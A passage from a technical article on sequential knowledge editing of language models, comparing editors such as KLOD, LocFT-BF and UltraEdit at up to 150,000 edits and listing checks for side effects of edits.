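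In the longest test, Jeong and colleagues made up to 150,000 zsRE edits. The model edited with KLOD still produced about 90% of the target tokens on the edit prompts, and its locality was around 60%, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF and 10% for UltraEdit. The model edited with UltraEdit also lost much of its general ability at this scale. KLOD and LocFT-BF train on all the edits together, so their results do not show that a model can be corrected one edit at a time for years. Li and colleagues' test was closer to that situation, as was the QAEdit sequence in which most editors lost nearly all their edits.

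### A small set of checks

The following checks cover the main kinds of damage. Each compares the edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. For a long series of edits, the tester should repeat the checks at regular intervals.

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Have both models answer questions about neighbouring subjects, and judge whether the answers mean the same | Changes to similar facts, including changes to a third answer |
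| Repeat those questions with the edited statement in front | Damage that appears only when the text mentions the edited subject |
| Ask other questions about the edited subject and count how often the target appears | Overproduction of the target |
| Have both models write about people from different groups, give the unedited model the new fact in its prompt, and rate the texts blind | Biased or dehumanising text that the edit caused |
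| Measure surprisal on several types of held-out text, and inspect the passages with the largest increases | Broad drift, and severe damage that an average hides |
| Run general benchmarks, and read a sample of free continuations | Lost abilities, repetition, and empty or meaningless output |
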